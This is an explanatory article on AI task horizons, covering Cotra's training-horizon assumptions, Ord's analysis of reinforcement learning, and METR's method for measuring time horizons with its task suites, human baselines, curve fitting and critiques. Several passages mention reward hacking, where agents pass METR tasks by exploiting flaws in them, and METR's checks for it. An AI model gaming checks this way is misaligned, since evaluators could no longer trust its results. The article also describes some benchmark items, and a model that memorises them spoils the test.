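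Misplaced credit makes each training step noisier. For a simplified version of the algorithm, Hilton and colleagues derived approximately how noisy:

variance of the training step ≈ Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong guesses, and neither depends on h. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and soon grows almost linearly with h. Since more examples average out the noise, an agent should need roughly A + B × h examples, where A and B depend on the model and on how well it has to perform.

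To check this, the researchers counted how many guesses each model made before its error rate fell to 1%. The counts fit a straight line of this form closely, though less so for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as h rose, which they suspect was due to badly chosen training settings.

The result differs from Cotra's assumption because of A, the part of the data requirement that doesn't depend on the horizon. If A were 100 times B, for example, raising the horizon from 1 to 10 steps would increase the data requirement by only 9%, while raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 steps would multiply it by about nine. Cotra's formula would multiply it by ten in both cases, so it may overestimate how much more data a longer horizon requires on tasks that are hard for other reasons. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether A ever becomes negligible on realistic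 tasks.

Real long tasks also have difficulties that this experiment left out. The agent's guesses had no later consequences, it never had to explore, and it got feedback at every step. An agent on a month-long project might get only one reward, at the end, and if it never succeeds it has nothing to learn from. Long tasks could therefore take more training than the straight line implies, and could even change the shape of the curve. The experiment supports the claim that the training needed eventually grows with the horizon, but it doesn't show how long a horizon a transformative model needs.

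### Which assumption has fared better?

Cotra moved towards short horizons within two years. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) dropped the first step of the long-horizon argument, the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because it would speed up progress until better AI systems could do the rest.

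Programming seemed suited to short-horizon training because there is a lot of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. Cotra also added a hypothesis in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Together with other changes, this moved Cotra's median from about 2050 to about 2040.

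Cotra kept the later steps of the argument. She had seen little evidence that meta-learning now needed little compute or that SGD had become as efficient as people. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern such as translation from two examples, but a bilingual person would understand that pattern immediately, so this wasn't evidence of learning a hard skill. Better evidence would be a model that had trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours.

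One commenter objected to the new first step, arguing that much recent progress had come from applying simple techniques with enormous amounts of compute. A model that replaced human programmers might therefore not speed up research very much. If that is right, efficient learning may still matter for a transformative model.

In a 2026 review, Alexander concluded that all three of Cotra's ranges were off by at least a factor of ten. Alexander ruled out seconds because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take an hour, without being generally intelligent. Years seemed unlikely because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year. The AI Futures Project had guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Alexander thought the errors in the ranges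 hardly affected the forecast, because a middle horizon alone gives almost the same date as the weighted mixture. The big error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while the actual rate turned out to be about 200%.

The conclusion about algorithmic progress seems sound, but the argument about seconds confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon measures how long the tasks an agent can finish take humans, while the effective horizon length is the wait for feedback in training. Alexander used the first to judge a hypothesis about the second. An agent that finishes hour-long tasks after training mostly on one-second feedback would be evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis. That hypothesis also concerned a model trained with about 10³¹ FLOP, far more than any published training run.

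How developers train agents is better evidence. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes how training has changed. Until about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training, in which a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Since then, they have followed pre-training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, often on verifiable tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the result.

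Attempts at a task in reinforcement learning, called episodes, have grown longer. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed around a million output tokens for the longest software tasks it could complete about half the time. If so, training on such tasks would require episodes of about that length.

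By Cotra's figures, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens correspond to about 3,000 years of reading, or roughly three tokens per second. At that rate, an episode of 10,000 tokens lasts nearly an hour of subjective time, and one of a million tokens lasts between three and four days. Both are in Cotra's medium range. But the compute formula uses the average horizon over all the data, and pre-training supplies an enormous number of data points that are one token long.

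Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then runs 10 million reinforcement learning episodes of 100,000 tokens each. The episodes total 1 trillion tokens, but the average horizon across all the training is only 1.1 tokens. Reinforcement learning would have to use about 100 times as many tokens as pre-training to raise that average to 32 subjective seconds, the median of Cotra's short range. By Cotra's rule for averages, the current recipe therefore has a very short effective horizon unless reinforcement learning uses far more tokens than pre-training. The recipe resembles the mixture that Kokotajlo and Shah had agreed was possible.

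So far, the short-horizon assumption has described the training of useful agents much better. Developers did not need subjective years of feedback to get agents that can do hours of human work, and they found ways to keep the average horizon short well before 2030. Cotra admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that measured time horizons were growing faster than she had forecast. It is less clear whether a model trained this way can learn an unfamiliar job as a person does, because developers train most heavily on programming and mathematics.

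### How much can a model learn from a long episode?

Ord expects training to become less efficient as episodes get longer, because a model gets little information from each one. A language model chooses each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so learning which one comes next gives it at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Ord estimates that once the model predicts text fairly well, it gets only about 3 bits per token.

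In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, each episode, however long, gives the model at most one bit of information. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. An episode gives 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%, which is a problem for developers who want to make an agent very reliable.

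| Type of training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, once well under way | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

As in Cotra's formula, the compute needed for feedback grows in proportion to the length of the task. But Cotra calculated the number of data points from the size of the model, whereas Ord makes no claim about how many bits a model needs. If a model has already learned most of what a task requires in pre-training, it might learn the rest from a few thousand well-chosen bits.

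Ord discusses several other reasons why the gap could matter less than the table suggests. The figures are upper limits, and a model may use only part of the information in either kind of training. A developer can also award partial credit, which gives the model more than one bit per episode. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is almost useless.

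Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large improvements in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills very well but does little to broaden a model's abilities. DeepMind's agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training on text covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind, and new versions of GPT gained abilities that surprised their makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. If he is right, success at long tasks in one field is weaker evidence of general capability than it would have been in 2022.

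Ord also estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI's reasoning models needed about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. An essay version, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could make early increases on this scale because they had started from very little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon.

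Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Ord's estimate does rest on one company's models. The limit on information per episode is much better established than the estimate of what that limit will cost developers.

Agents' recent success at very long software tasks also doesn't show that developers have found an efficient way to train on long episodes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Redwood Research expected a time horizon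 of hours or days at a 90% success rate.

A commenter on that post argued that agents do well on the longest of these tasks mainly because the work is easy to divide and delegate, and only partly because developers can train on it. This is Cotra's suggestion about building long work from short steps, applied to whole software projects. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to split among many people who each know little about the whole. An agent doing such work would have to build up its own understanding over weeks or months, as Cotra's long-horizon argument assumed.

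## How is an AI's time horizon measured?

The time horizons that exceeded Cotra's forecast were estimated with a method METR first published in March 2025. METR times people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

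### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. This suite is now known as TH1.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One question lists four files and asks which is most likely to contain a password (credentials.txt). Others involve filling in a missing word of code or choosing which team at a company should investigate an alert. METR needed such short tasks to measure early models, because GPT-3 failed everything in the other two collections. METR wrote the questions before running any AI model on them, so that it could not favour tasks that models were good at.

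Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) supplies 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent gets examples of data in an old and a new format and must work out the conversion rules and write a script that applies them. Each task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. An agent can do all of them by typing commands.

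RE-Bench adds seven problems from machine-learning research that should take an expert about eight hours each. One starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, are in the wrong order. The task is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the METR researcher David Rein gave several reasons for the focus on software. The dangers METR worries about most depend on skill at programming, cybersecurity and AI research, which are also the fields where developers put in the most effort. A program can also check whether code works, but not whether a short story is good. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train on them.

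### Timing people

METR calls a timed human attempt at a task a baseline. The baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement for this work, offered $100 an hour and did not require formal credentials. Applicants did a paid sample task instead.

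Testers could search the internet and take untimed breaks, but the advertisement ruled out language models. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Everyone who completed a task earned a bonus of $50 for each hour that testers needed on average, and the fastest earned another $100 per hour. On a task that took testers four hours on average, the fastest would get $600 and the other successful testers $200 each.

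METR timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks, using a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. The usual set-up adds several seconds or more, which is far too much for a two-second task. For RE-Bench, testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR assigns each of these tasks a human time of eight hours.

For an HCAST task, the human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one tester takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein explained that some people take much longer than others, and METR did not want a slow attempt to dominate the estimate. According to METR, ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

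The calculation excludes failed attempts. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because a substantial share seemed to have causes that don't apply to an AI. Some testers lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The pay also encouraged testers to guess quickly and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

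But people also fail because a task is hard. Ignoring those failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so an agent that solves them looks less capable than it is. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues counted the failures and calculated the testers' time horizon as if they were an AI, they got only about an hour and a half, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low.

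Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, had a different worry about using only successful attempts. Somebody who knows how might take a couple of minutes either to multiply 67 by 34 by hand or to solve a simple differential equation, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave this difference out. He said many benchmarks already measure whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and by that standard models look like geniuses, even though they may fail at something slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein hopes that human time comes closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, but called the idea "problematic and mushy".

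If no tester succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the time. METR did this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, partly from trial runs under looser conditions and partly from the times for similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), a study that uses the public HCAST tasks, describes these figures as forecasts by the task's creator. Rein thought one such task involved a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. At least one person has completed each task in the suite, but METR does not count attempts by its own staff or under different conditions as HCAST baselines.

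### Running and scoring the agents

Agents get the same tools as the human testers. In METR's basic 2025 scaffold, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with this scaffold, so METR gave it one in which the model proposes six commands at each step and rates them, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one. Apart from using a simpler prompt for SWAA, METR did not adapt the scaffolds to particular tasks.

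Each agent originally attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six attempts and checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. It also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for more by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

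Every attempt has to count as a success or a failure. Many tasks allow only these two results. For the others, METR sets a pass mark and counts any score below it as a failure. In HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the human testers were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

This rule has a large effect on the result. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Partial credit would have raised it to nearly two hours. The researchers think the higher figure overstates what the model can do, since it is easier to get half marks on average than to match human performance half the time.

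### From successes to a horizon

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

success probability = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the number inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t lowers the number inside σ by β. The fitted h and β are the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely.

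The idea comes from exam statistics, where a similar curve relates a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. Exam statisticians usually infer how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR instead rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so an agent's horizon doesn't depend on which other agents took the test.

Some tasks, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one, are so similar that an agent that can do one can probably do the other. METR groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

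METR uses the bootstrap method to find out how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

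These intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR at first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, who wrote the note explaining the wide intervals, had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. The intervals also don't account for errors in the human times. A 10% or 20% difference between two models' horizons therefore means little.

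### A worked example

In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve:

- For a success rate of 80%, the number inside σ has to be 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4.
- Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes log₂(720/70) ≈ 3.36 doublings.
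- The slope is therefore β ≈ 1.386 / 3.36 ≈ 0.41 per doubling.

METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.59 but leaves the predictions unchanged. For a one-hour task, log₂ 12 is about 3.58, so the number inside σ is 0.41 × 3.58 ≈ 1.47, and the predicted success rate is 81%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
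| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, with the predicted success rate falling from 81% for one-hour tasks to 33% for 40-hour tasks. But the last row is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours and few are close to that length. The interval for the horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities.

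The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and performs the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has improved.

The formula can produce a horizon for any success rate, including ones that the data cannot support. For Opus 4.6, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish such figures, because measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%, and METR would have to estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

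### What changed in TH1.1

TH1 had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, too few to measure the best agents of late 2025 well. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since TH1. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily pass by reward hacking.

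METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 new long tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. A horizon of 10 or 12 hours therefore depends heavily on researchers' judgement of how long the hardest tasks would take a person.

METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To test the effect of the move, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1, and that most of it came from the new tasks and chance.

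The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered a 2023 GPT-4's from 8.5 to 3.6. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so TH1 and TH1.1 do not measure exactly the same thing. The longer tasks narrowed the uncertainty; for Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure. An extra term had penalised steep slopes and made every curve a little too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 above include this correction.

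In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best agents could do almost all of it. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. A third suite, TH2, followed in November.

### Common misreadings

An agent can often do tasks well beyond its time horizon. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours and failed at some much shorter ones. The introduction to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly describes a model's score as the longest task it can complete, although the same page later explains the method correctly.

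A model may always succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail at others. According to METR, GPT-5's horizon on TH1 was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a two-hour task that GPT-5 has failed may therefore not help.

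People also cannot safely hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, but its curve predicts that it will fail at nearly a fifth of one-hour tasks. That may be acceptable if failures are obvious and easy to fix. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly if mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

The horizon is also often mistaken for run time, but giving an agent more hours to work does not in itself lengthen its horizon.

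A time horizon applies only to the kinds of task used to measure it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced engineer does in a working day, because the human completion times are for someone new to the project.

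## How fast have time horizons grown, and how reliable are the figures?

The longest measured 50% time horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. By November 2026 it had reached roughly a working week, according to news reports of METR's latest update. The table lists some of the models in between.

| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
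|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TH1 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | TH1 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | TH1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
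| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | about 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | about a working week | |

The GPT-2 figure appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and Lee gives the GPT-3.5 figure. METR published the figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 with TH1.1 in January 2026, before the March correction to the fitting procedure, so those for the newest models may be somewhat too high.

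The intervals get wider as the models improve. The top of the interval is less than three times the bottom for o3, but 13 times the bottom for Opus 4.6. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026, had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. METR does not trust measurements made with TH1.1 beyond that point.

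Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings. This took about seven years, so the average doubling took about six months. Later doublings came faster than earlier ones.

### How long does a doubling take?

The answer depends mostly on the year from which one starts counting. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. With TH1.1, it published these estimates:

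| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new suite. For models released since 2023, the change of suite alone cut the doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4.3 months. The new tasks lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the growth trend steeper. This part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

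On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for publicly available models on tasks that included the third suite, TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that TH2 contains tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the two main results as a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

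METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Both articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that figure came later, from models released since 2023. The new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) means about tenfold growth per year. It lies between TH1.1's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so TH2 supports the faster recent trend but does not by itself show a further speed-up.

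According to Faisal, the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in TH1.1. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. At the $100 an hour that METR has offered its testers, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $16,000 before bonuses, and some of the attempts would probably fail. The horizon of a working week therefore depends on how well researchers estimate the time people would need.

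### How much do the figures depend on METR's choices?

METR found an error in its fitting procedure that had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which slightly exaggerated growth. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry then looked for choices in the analysis that could also change the results, mainly using Opus 4.6, whose horizon is the most sensitive to them.

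The choice of tasks matters most, since a different selection could easily halve or double a horizon. METR's confidence intervals include this uncertainty but leave out most of the others Barry considered.

One of these is the shape of the curve. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail at a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Those few failures make the fitted curve shallower along its whole length. Barry tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because without the failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply on the hard ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

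Barry also fitted about ten other kinds of curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used the other tasks to predict the results on it. A version of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

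Horizon estimates also depend on whether they include tasks that are publicly available online. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On one task, repairing a language model with scrambled embeddings, Opus 4.5 succeeded in half of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in all of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

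The human times are also noisy. Barry calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. So a task that a researcher rates at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 hours or 160. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out across many tasks, but not at the top of the range. Some tasks are rated among the longest only because somebody overestimated them, which makes the best models' horizons too long.

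Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the human times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizons of the best models by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was possible. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

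Almost all of these changes lower the 50% horizons of the best models, and most affect older models less, so growth up to early 2026 was probably somewhat slower than the published figures indicate. Most of the adjusted horizons still fall within METR's confidence intervals, but this is partly because the intervals are wide.

### Is every doubling equally difficult?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the assumption with a flexible curve:

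log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. α is the model's ability, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the same for every model. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, which is a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Their spline can take almost any shape as long as it never falls.

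They also fitted a more elaborate version based on item-response theory, the exam statistics that METR's method draws on. It estimates each task's difficulty from both how long it takes humans and which models solve it, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. To test both versions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both versions scored better on average than the shared-slope formula, the best performer in Barry's comparison, on all 12 measures of accuracy.

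The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

This mainly affects GPT-4-era models. The predictions improved most for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points almost exactly matched METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' relative abilities, even where its figures in minutes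 are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

Their analysis also shows that a model's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Running an agent eight times on the same task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks, and METR has few long tasks to choose from.

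### Objections to the testers and the threshold

Witkin argues that METR bases its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is small, with about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. The sample is also unrepresentative, since most of the testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

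The direction of this bias in the horizons is less clear. Highly educated people who earn a bonus for speed may finish sooner than a typical engineer, which would make the tasks look shorter and the AI less capable. But METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, because the testers are new to each task.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than they should be, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed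 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor scales every horizon equally. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months at the recent pace and eight at the older one.

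An error can change the slope only if it depends on task length. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to better testers, which the public data cannot rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average tester, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. The noise Barry described has the opposite effect, because it makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

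METR's defenders also point out that horizons have grown at similar rates on other benchmarks. Witkin replied in the comments on Transformer, which published the critique, that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times, that their tasks are similarly artificial, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the errors have common causes, agreement between the benchmarks adds little support. This reply is fair, and its most damaging point is the one about training. Badly chosen testers mostly shift the whole trend line up or down, but companies that train more each year for this kind of task could make it steeper.

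In the 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care with which METR built its tasks, but rejects rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes people and an AI by the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One task is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Some of that time may reflect the number of rules to implement more than how hard each one is.

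The best reply to the first part of the objection is that the time humans take on METR's tasks does predict which ones an AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts difficulty well overall, and that the main exception is tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes. They also note that the link was weak when METR tried the method on questions about videos, so this reply applies only to the software tasks.

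The 50% threshold works better as a measurement than as a standard for useful work, since most employers would not keep an engineer who failed half their tasks. METR can measure a 50% horizon more reliably than a stricter one. In Barry's tests, changing the curve moved the 50% horizons of recent models by a third at most, while some of the 80% horizons doubled. In a note on the method's limits, METR's Thomas Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

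According to METR, 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons, so the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which take about one year at the recent pace and two at the older one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

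### Has growth really sped up?

There is fairly strong evidence that horizons have grown faster since about 2023 or 2024 than before. TH1 also shows a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period, so the evidence does not depend on the change of suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern in the older data, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

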